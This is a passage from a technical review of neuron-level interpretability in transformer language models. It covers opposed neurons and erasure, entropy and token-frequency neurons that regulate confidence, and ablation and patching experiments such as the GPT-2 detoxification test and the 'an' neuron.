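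Many neurons labeled orthogonal under the 0.5 cutoff show weaker versions of the same pattern, because they belong to clusters centered clearly above or below zero. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that strengthening neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", which would mean they contribute to factual recall. Gerstner and Schütze had not yet tested this by removing the neurons.

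A neuron can promote a word by weakening a direction. In OLMo-7B, a conditional weakening neuron in layer 29 promotes "these". Both its input vectors respond when "these" is absent from the residual stream and words like "today" or "nowadays" are present, as in a sentence about current social media where "these days" would fit. The neuron detects a direction that points away from "these" and weakens it, which raises "these".

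A weakening neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B is harder to interpret. Its value vector points away from "again", its linear input vector points toward "again", and its gate vector points mostly the opposite way. Its effect depends on the signs of both readings:

| Gate reading | Linear reading | Coefficient | Effect on "again" | Typical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Lowers it | Punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead" |
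| Positive | Negative | Negative | Raises it | No obvious connection to "again" |
| Slightly negative | Positive | Slightly negative | Raises it a little | "once", where "again" could follow |

Gerstner and Schütze suspect that, in text with no obvious connection to "again", unrelated information has accidentally pushed the residual stream away from the word and the neuron corrects this. After "once", the neuron reinforces a prediction that is already present, although its weights put it in the weakening class. They chose this neuron because its token list was unusually clear, so it may not be typical.

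Old and new models seem to differ sharply when their neurons are compared by weights, but part of the difference disappears when the comparison includes how the neurons behave on real text. The opposed neurons in GPT-2 and the token detectors in OPT are mostly in early layers, while the weakening neurons in gated models are mostly in late ones. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that the internal structure of gated models is quite different.

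### Testing whether the pairing is learned

Oh and colleagues replace the raw input weights with an effective input direction, ū. This is the direction in which a small change to the residual stream raises the neuron's coefficient fastest, averaged over a sample of text. They define the pairing coordinate as

pairing coordinate = ū · v = length of ū × length of v × cos(ū, v)

A neuron with a negative coordinate is "opposed", meaning that a small push along its input direction makes it write in the opposite direction. Longer vectors make the coordinate larger in magnitude, so it measures how strongly an opposed neuron counteracts the push as well as the angle between the vectors.

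In three 405-million-parameter models with ungated GELU neurons, 83.2% of the neurons were opposed after training, compared with about half before. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest coordinates in absolute value, 98.5% were opposed.

Their re-pairing test checks whether it matters which value vector belongs to which input direction. For a given input, each neuron contributes a matrix, the outer product of its value vector and its input direction. The sum of these matrices, J, describes how the whole MLP layer's output responds to small changes in its input. They score its symmetry as

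symmetry = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖²

Here ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in J and its transpose, and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. The score is 1 if every neuron writes along exactly the line it reads, in the same or the opposite direction. It is close to zero if the read and write vectors are unrelated.

Oh and colleagues then shuffled the value vectors among the neurons of each layer 999 times. The original pairing scored higher than all 999 shuffles in every trained model, but fell within the shuffled range in untrained models. Training therefore matches value vectors to particular input directions. The symmetry score can't show whether a value vector agrees with its input direction or opposes it, so the evidence for opposition comes from the pairing coordinates.

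In the middle layers, only about a third of the symmetry came from individual neurons' own input and value vectors. The rest came from pairs of neurons whose value vectors lie along each other's input directions. A neuron can therefore help remove something it doesn't detect, and the cosine between its own input and value vectors won't show this.

The token lists seldom show it either. Most opposed neurons had inputs and outputs on unrelated subjects, but there were exceptions. In a small model trained on books, neurons that fired on female names and titles lowered "her" and "she". In another, trained on children's stories, neurons that fired on words about eating lowered "eat", "ate", "hungry" and "food".

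### Closed gates reverse the sign

In the first layer of the gated model OLMo-1B, only one neuron in 200 looks opposed based on the raw weights. Using effective input directions, Oh and colleagues found that 199 in 200 are opposed. The difference comes from the Swish function, which is slightly negative when the gate reading is negative.

A strengthening neuron can subtract a little of what it detects when its gate is closed. For example, if its linear reading is 5 and Swish returns −0.1, the coefficient is −0.5. This effect is small for one neuron, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token in ten gated models.

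The combined effect was measured by removing the previous layer's output from an MLP layer's input and checking how the layer's own output changed. Damping is how much less the layer writes along a direction because that direction is in its input. Strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for between 71% and 140% of the damping of the previous layer's output. The share can exceed 100% because strengthening neurons with open gates offset some of the damping.

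In Llama 3.2 1B, MLP layers damp the previous layer's output by about half its length. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the closed-gate values in a single layer to zero, that layer's damping disappeared. Damping also has other sources. In the part of OLMo-1B that they studied, removing the closed-gate values still left 63% of neurons opposed, down from 97%.

Gated models remove information in early and middle layers, but much of the removal comes from neurons that look like strengthening neurons, judging by their weights. In GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, the damping comes from active neurons with opposing weights. Dam and Gopalakrishnan add that Gerstner and colleagues (2026) found that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative.

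### How many neurons reach the logits directly

Oh and colleagues surveyed the neurons in the same three 405-million-parameter models and found that only one in twelve clearly moves the logits. They measured each neuron at its strongest activations, and the cutoff was a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. If those logits are 8 and 6, for example, a neuron passes by moving the logits by 0.5.

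Besides these neurons and the seven in ten that act mainly on later layers, about 10% had only weak effects on the logits. Neurons for numbers, dates, citations and non-Latin text formed a separate group of about 8%, regardless of how strongly they affected the logits.

With that group included, 10.6% of all neurons passed the cutoff of 0.25. A cutoff of 0.20 raises the share to 16.8%, and one of 0.30 lowers it to 7.0%. A quarter of the gap is a large effect for one neuron, since Oskin's accounting suggests that predictions usually depend on dozens of contributions.

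Large pushes are rarer on ordinary text than the census suggests. Of the neurons that had passed the cutoff, only 31% still passed it at the 99th percentile of their own activations, and 1% passed it at their median activation.

In the census, nearly 5% of all neurons fell into classes named as promoters of some kind of word, and about 1.2% fell into classes named as suppressors. Language models assigned these labels. A second model independently labeled a sample and agreed on the broad family for 92% of those neurons, but on the exact class for only 76%.

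### Memory management

The residual stream has a fixed number of dimensions, and each layer can only add to it, so to remove something, a layer has to write its opposite. Models may do this to clear information that later layers no longer need, an idea researchers call memory management. Gerstner and Schütze trace a version of the idea to Elhage and colleagues, who suggested in 2022 that neurons with opposing weights might conditionally delete information.

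Erasure makes direct contributions misleading in two ways. Suppose an early component writes a vector that raises the logit of "school" by 3, and a later neuron detects that vector and removes most of it, lowering the logit by 2.5. The early component's direct contribution is 3, although its net effect is only 0.5. The later neuron's direct contribution makes it look like a strong suppressor of "school", although it may only be removing what the early component wrote. If a researcher removes the early component, the later neuron has less to erase, so it lowers the logit by less.

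In their 405-million-parameter models, Oh and colleagues compared direct effects on the correct token's logit with total effects, which include the response of later layers. Less than a tenth of the direct effect typically remained for the 16 most strongly paired neurons in each layer, compared with about three quarters for the neurons that pushed the logits most strongly. Most of the latter are in the last layers, where little computation remains that could cancel their effects.

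Opposed neurons can also promote the correct token. Of 381 strongly opposed neurons in one of the models, 373 shortened the residual stream on average, but 167 raised the correct token's logit relative to the others.

Erasure might account for some of the large, opposing contributions that Oskin measured. If early components write information that later ones remove, both the writes and the removals will be counted, even though little of either reaches the output. Oskin's idea of housekeeping is similar, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the downward push comes from erasure.

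### Why neurons oppose what they detect

One explanation is that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, Patrawala and colleagues proposed this in 2025 after finding that neighboring layers write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families. They did not test the explanation.

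Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether the next layer rejects bad guesses by replacing the previous layer's output with a random vector of the same length and rerunning the next layer. If it does reject bad guesses, it should leave a random vector mostly unchanged. In the nine models where the layers measurably cancelled, the next layer damped the real output only 1.11 to 1.26 times as strongly as the random vector. In the six models with the most cancellation, it damped random vectors drawn to resemble the previous layer's usual output almost the same amount as the real output.

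They also separated the parts of the previous layer's output that made the model's predictions worse from the parts that made them better. In seven models, the next MLP layer damped both at rates within 2.5% of each other. The test was sensitive enough to detect selective removal, since it clearly picked up an artificial rejector that removed a quarter of the most harmful parts.

The evidence against rejection is strong but incomplete. In three models with weak cancellation, random-direction damping accounted for only 40% to 50% of the cancellation. This met a criterion Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for refuting their claim that most of the cancellation is generic. They also found that, in three models, directions for tokens that don't fit the context received 4% to 14% more damping than directions for tokens that do, which would be a small amount of rejection in vocabulary terms.

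General damping seems to explain most opposed neurons better than erasure does. Oh and colleagues removed the part of every value vector that lies along its neuron's own input direction. Doing this in all layers at once raised the loss by 21 to 22, while random guessing would give a loss of only about 10.8. Most of the increase came from removing a single direction shared by the neurons in each layer. Removing the shared part one layer at a time raised the loss by a total of about 6, compared with less than 0.4 for the parts specific to individual neurons. The models clearly depend on the damping, but much less on each neuron removing its own trigger.

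The damping depends on the training text, so it isn't just a side effect of the architecture. When Oh and colleagues trained small models on shuffled tokens, the strongly opposed neurons didn't form. Keeping the order within groups of four tokens restored more than half of the effect, and groups of 32 restored all of it. In shuffled text, the current token doesn't help predict the next one, so there is little benefit in replacing information about the current token with information about the next. This fits the memory-management explanation, but Oh and colleagues leave open which property of ordered text matters.

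Gated models also don't need all of the damping. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5 0.5B while gradually reducing its closed-gate values to zero. The damping disappeared and did not return, and the loss rose by 0.165. They also trained small models from scratch without closed-gate values. These models took 8.7 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary versions reached after 5.7 billion, and developed only 18% to 37% as much damping. The slower learning may have other causes, since removing the closed-gate values also removes anything else they do.

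In another experiment, Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether erased information would have disrupted later layers by restoring what an MLP layer had removed from the previous layer's output. This raised the loss 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as adding a vector of the same length taken from another text, and the increase arose in later layers. The restored information may have interfered with those layers' computations, as memory management would predict. But the layers had also been trained on a residual stream without that information, so its unfamiliarity alone might have raised the loss.

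The case for targeted erasure is clearest for token detectors, which suppress the same word that triggers them. Even there, the evidence comes from matching activations with token lists. Voita and colleagues did not switch off the "school" neuron to test whether the model would start repeating the word or later layers would use the space less well.

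## Neurons that adjust confidence: entropy and token frequency

Some neurons near the output, called entropy neurons, write value vectors with large norms that push every logit by nearly the same amount, so sorting tokens by their static scores reveals little. These neurons can still make the model more or less confident because they increase the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalization then divides everything in it by a larger number.

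### How a long vector flattens a prediction

Suppose three tokens have logits of 3, 2 and 1. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The entropy of a prediction measures how spread out it is:

entropy = − sum of p(t) · log p(t) over the whole vocabulary

If three tokens have logits of 3, 2 and 1, the entropy is about 0.83 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Suppose a neuron doubles the length of the residual stream by writing in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores. The normalization then halves the logits to 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the entropy rises to about 1.02 nats, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

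To double the stream's length from 10 to 20, the neuron has to add a perpendicular vector of length 17.3, because perpendicular lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 increases the stream's length only to 11.2, which shrinks the logits by about 11%.

### Fixing one neuron's activation

Gurnee and colleagues found this mechanism while studying the neurons with the largest weights. They expected these neurons to be important because weight decay penalizes large weights during training. Most of them fired only at the start of a text. Neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer, had the 15th-largest weights in one copy of GPT-2 medium, and its static scores varied less than those of any other neuron in the model. With no later layer to influence and almost no direct effect on the logits, it could substantially affect the output only through the normalization.

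To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising neuron 945's activation greatly increased the normalization's divisor and the entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident.

Neuron 2882 in layer 22 writes in nearly the opposite direction (the cosine between the two value vectors is −0.886). Raising its activation reduced the divisor and the entropy. Adding a vector can reduce the residual stream's norm only by cancelling part of what is already there, so this neuron's effect depends on what other components have written.

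In some cases, raising neuron 945's activation lowered the entropy, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the mechanism may be more complicated. One possible reason is that the residual stream already has a component opposite to the neuron's direction, so a moderate activation cancels that component and shortens the stream. They also caution that fixing an activation at chosen values doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to express uncertainty on ordinary text.

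### Freezing the normalization

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured what entropy neurons do at their natural activations. They picked six neurons from the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 that had long value vectors and little variance in their static scores. On 25,600 tokens of web text, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, ignoring the direction of the change. They then repeated the ablation with the normalization's divisor frozen at its original value. This gives two quantities:

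- total effect = average size of the change in loss when the divisor can change
- direct effect = average size of the change in loss when the divisor is frozen

The share of the effect that depends on the normalization is then

1 − direct effect / total effect

If ablating a neuron typically changes the loss by 0.010, but by only 0.002 with the divisor frozen, then 80% of the effect comes through the divisor. For 100 random neurons, the total effect and the direct effect (measured with the divisor frozen) were about the same. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

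A direct contribution calculated with a fixed divisor leaves out this effect. The same problem affects attention heads as well as entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed-divisor estimates for the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 with the effect of subtracting each head's output and recalculating the divisor. On average, the estimates were off by about half the size of the true effect. The comparison used raw logits, so part of the error may be a shift common to all tokens, which doesn't change the softmax output.

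Stolfo and colleagues also explain how such a long vector can have so little direct effect. In the singular value decomposition of the smallest GPT-2's unembedding matrix, the singular values drop almost to zero at around the 755th of 768, leaving about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits. They call these directions an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into it. Cancedda linked this same weak end of the spectrum to attention sinks.

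Similar neurons also appear in GPT-2 medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Normalization accounts for about 80% of the neurons' effect in the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, most of the effect remains when the divisor is frozen, so the neurons do more than rescale the logits.

One possible reason for the difference is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the version trained with it had a more pronounced null space in its unembedding matrix. They suggest that dropout encourages entropy neurons to form, but the comparison didn't examine the neurons themselves.

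### Pushing toward or away from common tokens

Stolfo and colleagues also describe a type of neuron that adjusts confidence by directly changing the logits. They start from the unigram distribution, which gives each token's overall frequency in a body of text. A model with no useful context could do no better than predict these frequencies. In Pythia 410M, less confident predictions tend to be closer to the unigram distribution.

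A token frequency neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the log of that token's frequency. Suppose one token is 1,000 times as common as another, and a neuron adds 0.1 times the log frequency to every logit. The common token's probability then doubles relative to the rare one's. The neuron's token list would have common tokens at one end and rare ones at the other, with no shared topic.

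To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues adapted the frozen-normalization test. They ablated each last-layer neuron twice, and the second time they restored the logits' component along the frequency direction. If the loss changed much less the second time, the neuron had acted mainly through token frequency. In the smallest GPT-2 model and Pythia 1B, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of some neurons. A few neurons had a larger effect when that direction was held constant, so their effect along it had partly offset their other effects.

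Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet it brings the model's predictions closer to the unigram distribution. The sign of a neuron's effect on common tokens therefore doesn't show whether it moves predictions toward that distribution or away from it. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. This may be too strong, because their measure compares each prediction separately with the unigram distribution. A model can give rare tokens less probability than their overall frequency at most positions and much more at a few, and still get that frequency right on average.

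Two later papers, *Emergent Specialization* and *Distributed Specialization* (both 2025), extend this work to last-layer neurons with an unusually large influence on rare tokens. Liu (2025) found in *No Clustering, No Routing* that such neurons in GPT-2 XL and Pythia are spread out and don't form separate modules. *Distributed Specialization* selects neurons by how much ablating them changes the loss on rare tokens, so a neuron that promotes one rare word could be selected without being a token frequency neuron.

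### Hedging on repeated text

A model's loss is high when it is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 0.99. Halving the logits reduces this to 0.91. If the prediction is right, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.10, and if it is wrong, the loss falls from 4.6 to 2.4. Halving the logits therefore lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

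Neuron 2378 in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 seems to lower the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average and compared the loss on individual tokens with and without the cap. The neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and reduced it on confident mistakes. In one passage, the model wrongly expects "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron activates and reduces the loss.

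Repeated text is useful for studying how neurons adjust confidence, because the model can become very confident by copying. Attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages and repeated each one immediately. When they fixed neuron 2378's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to 70%. Entropy is already low there, so a large percentage drop can be a small absolute change. For naturally repeated six-token phrases, entropy fell by up to 20%.

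Limiting two of the other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy instead. Neuron 2870 fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is less certain. For example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce someone else.

Stolfo and colleagues traced part of the signal back to an induction head in layer 5. Neuron 2378's average activation during repetition fell from about 9 to about 4 when they forced the head to attend only to the first token of the text, which effectively turns the head off. The activation was still about 8 when they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general signal that text is repeating and much less to which token comes next. Later components probably carry the signal, since the head's direct contribution to the neuron often has the wrong sign.

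In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link in models that answer questions from documents supplied in the prompt. Ablating five induction heads reduced the activity of entropy neurons in all three models tested, while ablating random heads made little difference. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, but ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

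This could be a problem for software that uses high entropy to flag invented answers, because the neurons also raise entropy when the model has correctly copied from a document. Kuleshova and colleagues therefore reduce the entropy score when induction heads are active. For Llama 2 7B, this improved detection of unsupported answers on one question-answering dataset from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the score on a summarization dataset stayed at 0.60. The improvement doesn't confirm that entropy neurons were the problem, because induction activity alone scored between 0.67 and 0.73 across four settings and may just add useful information.

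### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

If entropy neurons restrain copying, removing them might make a model more likely to repeat a false statement from its prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can complete this with its stored answer (France), the prompt's answer (Italy) or something else.

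They replaced the activation of each entropy neuron in the last layer with its average. These neurons make up less than about 0.2% of the layer. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of equal size. The table shows percentages, with the average for the random sets in parentheses.

| Model | All answers that changed type | Stored answers that became the prompt's | Other answers that became the prompt's |
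|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1 | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. In four of the five models, ablating these neurons turned more of the "other" answers into copies than ablating random neurons did. But the evidence that entropy neurons protect stored knowledge is weak. In three models, ablating them changed stored answers to the prompt's answer less often than ablating random neurons did. At most 1% of all answers changed type in any model.

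A small effect is what the mechanism predicts. The models always chose their top-ranked token, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which one that is. The changes must come mainly from the part of the neurons' output that does reach the logits. (The fixed bias that some models add after normalizing could also alter the order slightly.)

The result also depends on the replacement value. In GPT-2, replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value instead of its average changed 93.8% of answers. Some of the selected neurons also may not be entropy neurons in the original sense. Tighidet and colleagues chose them for their small effect on the logits and their overlap with the null space. Those in Llama 3 8B have shorter value vectors than the layer's other neurons.

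### Restraint in the final layer

Confidence can also fall late in the network because the last layer promotes other tokens. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct capital city across the layers of the smallest GPT-2, with 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The probability rose in the later layers and then dropped sharply at the end.

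Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to two causes. Most attention heads in the last layer attend to the first token, and many of them copy common tokens such as "the" and "and" from there to the prediction position. The last MLP layer then appears to push the residual stream away from the correct answer and toward an average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by token frequency. When they blocked the attention to earlier positions and subtracted a constant part of the MLP's output, the probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

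The evidence about the direction of the MLP's push is less clear. Lv and colleagues projected the constant part of the MLP's output onto the plane containing the correct answer's vector and the average vector, and compared the projection with the direction from the answer to the average. The cosine was 0.976 in GPT-2 medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 large, but relatively small in the smallest GPT-2. Large cosines can easily arise by chance in a plane, where a randomly oriented vector would reach 0.661 about 27% of the time and 0.976 about 7%. Lv and colleagues call the explanation of the MLP's role "anecdotal" because they could test it only in GPT-2 models.

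Lv and colleagues interpret the drop in the last layer as protection against overconfidence. But the capital isn't the only reasonable continuation of these prompts, and without examples the model often ranks a safe word such as "not" higher. The drop was smaller when the prompt included one or two completed examples. Some of it may therefore reflect uncertainty about how the sentence continues, even when the model can recall the capital. Raising the capital's probability makes the model better at answering the question but could make it worse at predicting ordinary text.

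### Better calibration or just less confidence

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Raising entropy improves calibration only where the model is overconfident. Stolfo and colleagues describe entropy neurons as calibrating the model, but they measured entropy and loss rather than calibration. Their total effect measure also doesn't distinguish increases in loss from decreases, so it can't show that the neurons help on average.

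Baroni and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They removed normalization from GPT-2 models by replacing each divisor with a constant, one normalization layer at a time, and fine-tuning the models to adapt. With a constant divisor, entropy neurons can't rescale the logits. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

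The model without normalization is clearly overconfident, but the entropy neurons may account for only part of this. Removing normalization also changed the inputs to every attention and MLP layer, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that this contributed, because the increase in overconfidence was so large.

They also ablated the three strongest entropy neurons one at a time, replacing each neuron's activation with its average. Ablating any of them raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without normalization. Because these neurons barely change the order of the tokens, the higher loss suggests they usually adjust confidence in a useful way.

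Entropy neurons could lower a model's loss without lowering its calibration error as usually measured. For example, suppose a model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.8 in two kinds of text, and is right 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. Over equal amounts of both, it is right 80% of the time, so its measured calibration error is zero. A neuron that changed the probability to 0.9 in the first kind and 0.7 in the second would reduce the average loss from 0.50 to 0.47 and leave the calibration error at zero.

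A model might also become calibrated without any neurons dedicated to the task. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary next-token training is enough to produce calibration when a model can predict how its own answers are distributed, and that later reinforcement learning can break it. Entropy neurons may be one way that training produces calibration. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Joshi and colleagues that late layers correct the model's calibration on multiple-choice tests, which fits the location of entropy neurons. But that result concerns whole layers, so other components could be responsible.

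A more decisive experiment would ablate only the entropy neurons and measure calibration error on ordinary text. It would then divide all the logits by a single constant chosen to minimize the loss. If this restored the original loss, the neurons would mainly be setting an overall level of confidence. If the loss stayed higher, they would be adjusting confidence to the text, which a single constant cannot do.

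## Switching neurons on and off: does the token list predict the effect?

Entropy neurons have nearly flat token lists, so researchers had to change their activations to find out what they do. The same kind of experiment can check a readable list. If "thank" and "thanks" are at the top of a neuron's list, raising its coefficient should make polite words more likely, and removing the neuron should make them less likely in texts where it normally fires strongly. The measured effect can still differ from what the list predicts, because later layers also respond to the change.

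### What an intervention can establish

A neuron or group of neurons is sufficient for an effect if its activity is enough to produce the effect, and necessary if the effect disappears without that activity. It is specific if it affects the tokens and texts it should and no others. Testing all three properties takes more than one experiment.

| Intervention | What a clear result supports | What it leaves open |
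|---|---|---|
| Fix the coefficient at a high value | Sufficiency of the amplified neuron | Whether the neuron has this effect at its usual activations |
| Copy the neuron's activation from one text into another ("patching") | Sufficiency at a natural activation, for those two texts | Whether the model could do without the neuron |
| Remove one neuron | Necessity of that neuron | If little changes, whether the neuron does nothing or others cover for it |
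| Remove a group | Necessity of the group | Which members matter |
| Keep a group and remove the other neurons around it | Sufficiency of the group | Whether the full model depends on it |
| Repeat with unrelated neurons or unrelated texts | Specificity | Whether the effect comes from the tokens on the list |

To test the list itself, a researcher has to predict from it which tokens will change and then check those tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues came close to this with their output test, but they amplified the neurons.

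### Turning up polite words in GPT-2

Geva and colleagues ran an early amplification test in 2022. They reasoned that if MLP layers work by promoting tokens, switching on neurons for harmless words should make GPT-2 less toxic. In less than five minutes, they searched the token lists of the 24-layer GPT-2 for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten value vectors from layers 14 to 23. One list has "thank", "thanks" and "apologies" near the top, and another has "peaceful", "stable" and "healthy". A third is less clear, with "free", "fit", "legal" and "und".

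They set all ten coefficients to 3, a fairly high value for this model, and had it continue 1,225 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. An automatic grader, the Perspective API, scored each 20-token continuation. The table also gives perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

| Method | Continuations judged toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
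| Ten hand-picked value vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors chosen with the automatic grader | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing (lowers words that a toxic instruction would favor) | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Filter that blocks banned words | 46.9% | – |

Amplifying the hand-picked vectors cut toxic continuations by 47%. For comparison, Geva and colleagues amplified ten vectors drawn at random from those whose top 30 tokens the grader scored as clearly non-toxic, and this cut toxicity by only 10%. The particular words on the lists therefore seem to matter, not just whether they are harmless.

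General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result either. The hand-picked vectors raised perplexity by 17%, an increase of about 0.15 in average loss. The comparison vectors raised it by 10% but had little effect on toxicity. However, the comparison covers only two sets of ten vectors, and a longer value vector makes a larger update at the same coefficient, so vector length could explain some of the difference.

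The experiment is weak evidence about what the ten neurons do in normal operation. They may hardly fire on toxic prompts, in which case they have little effect on how polite or rude GPT-2 usually is. Removing them and checking whether toxicity rises would test this. It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the neurons directly raising the probability of the listed words. Once GPT-2 has written "thank you", its next few words are likely to be polite even if the neurons have no further effect. Counting the listed words in the continuations, and grading the text that follows them, would help to separate the direct effect from this indirect one.

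### A neuron for "an"

A narrower token list allows a more precise prediction. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) asked how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the word that follows. Their prompt describes picking a pear from a pear tree, then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gives "an" a 64% probability. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it predicts "a".

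Miller and Neo ran the lemon version, copied in activations from the apple version one component at a time, and measured how much of the original gap between the logits of "an" and "a" each copy restored. Neuron 892 in layer 31 restored 50% of it. Copying the whole MLP layer restored 49%, so the layer's other neurons contributed nothing on balance.

The token list suggests that the neuron restores the gap by raising "an" directly. Its static score for "an" is far above its scores for most other tokens, so adding its value vector to the residual stream raises "an". No other neuron in the model has a static score for "an" nearly as high. The neuron could instead restore the gap by lowering "a", or by activating a later neuron that raises "an", but the direct explanation is simpler.

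Because one prompt is weak evidence, Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more strongly the neuron fired, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the patching experiment.

The same approach worked less well for a neuron in layer 28 that Miller and Neo had selected for its unusually exclusive match with "though". Its activation tracked the model's predictions of "though" much less closely, because the neuron also promotes "however". The rest of its token list shows this, so naming the neuron after its top token would be a mistake. Miller and Neo then searched for neurons and tokens that are each other's best match. The five most exclusive pairs, which have the clearest lists in the model, all showed strong correlations between the neuron's activation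 and the model's prediction of the token.

They copied the activation in but never removed it, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 Large needs neuron 892. They also warn that attention heads or a combination of weaker neurons could predict the same token, and that later layers could cancel what a neuron writes.

### Six neurons that act after "an"

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested necessity and sufficiency for thousands of small groups in Llama 3.1 8B. To find candidates, they scored every neuron on ten million prompts:

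score = | activation × gradient of the top prediction's log-probability |

The gradient measures how fast the log-probability changes as the activation changes, so it includes indirect effects. The five highest-scoring neurons in each layer were kept, and those that appeared together unusually often were grouped into "communities".

One community has six neurons, each in a different layer from 2 to 14. Once "an" is in the text, the community promotes words that begin with a vowel sound, so it acts one step later than Miller and Neo's neuron.

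Shilov and colleagues measured the damage from each intervention as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new predictions. As a rough guide, if the model had been certain of one token, a divergence of 0.06 would lower that token's probability to 94%, 0.68 to 51%, and 4.56 to 1%.

On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The opposite test kept the six neurons and four others that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. This gave a median divergence of only 0.053. The six neurons are therefore necessary on most of these prompts and, together with the other four, sufficient within their own layers when attention and the other MLP layers run as usual.

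Removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers, including the community, gave a median divergence of 3.15, which is lower than when only the community was removed. The other neurons may push the model toward unsuitable words when the community is not there to outweigh them.

To see how much each of the community's six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues tested every on/off combination of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed both tests. They kept the other neurons in those layers off, except for the four widely used ones.

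| Community members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. A researcher who removed only this neuron would conclude that it was unimportant. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally but can partly substitute for one another.

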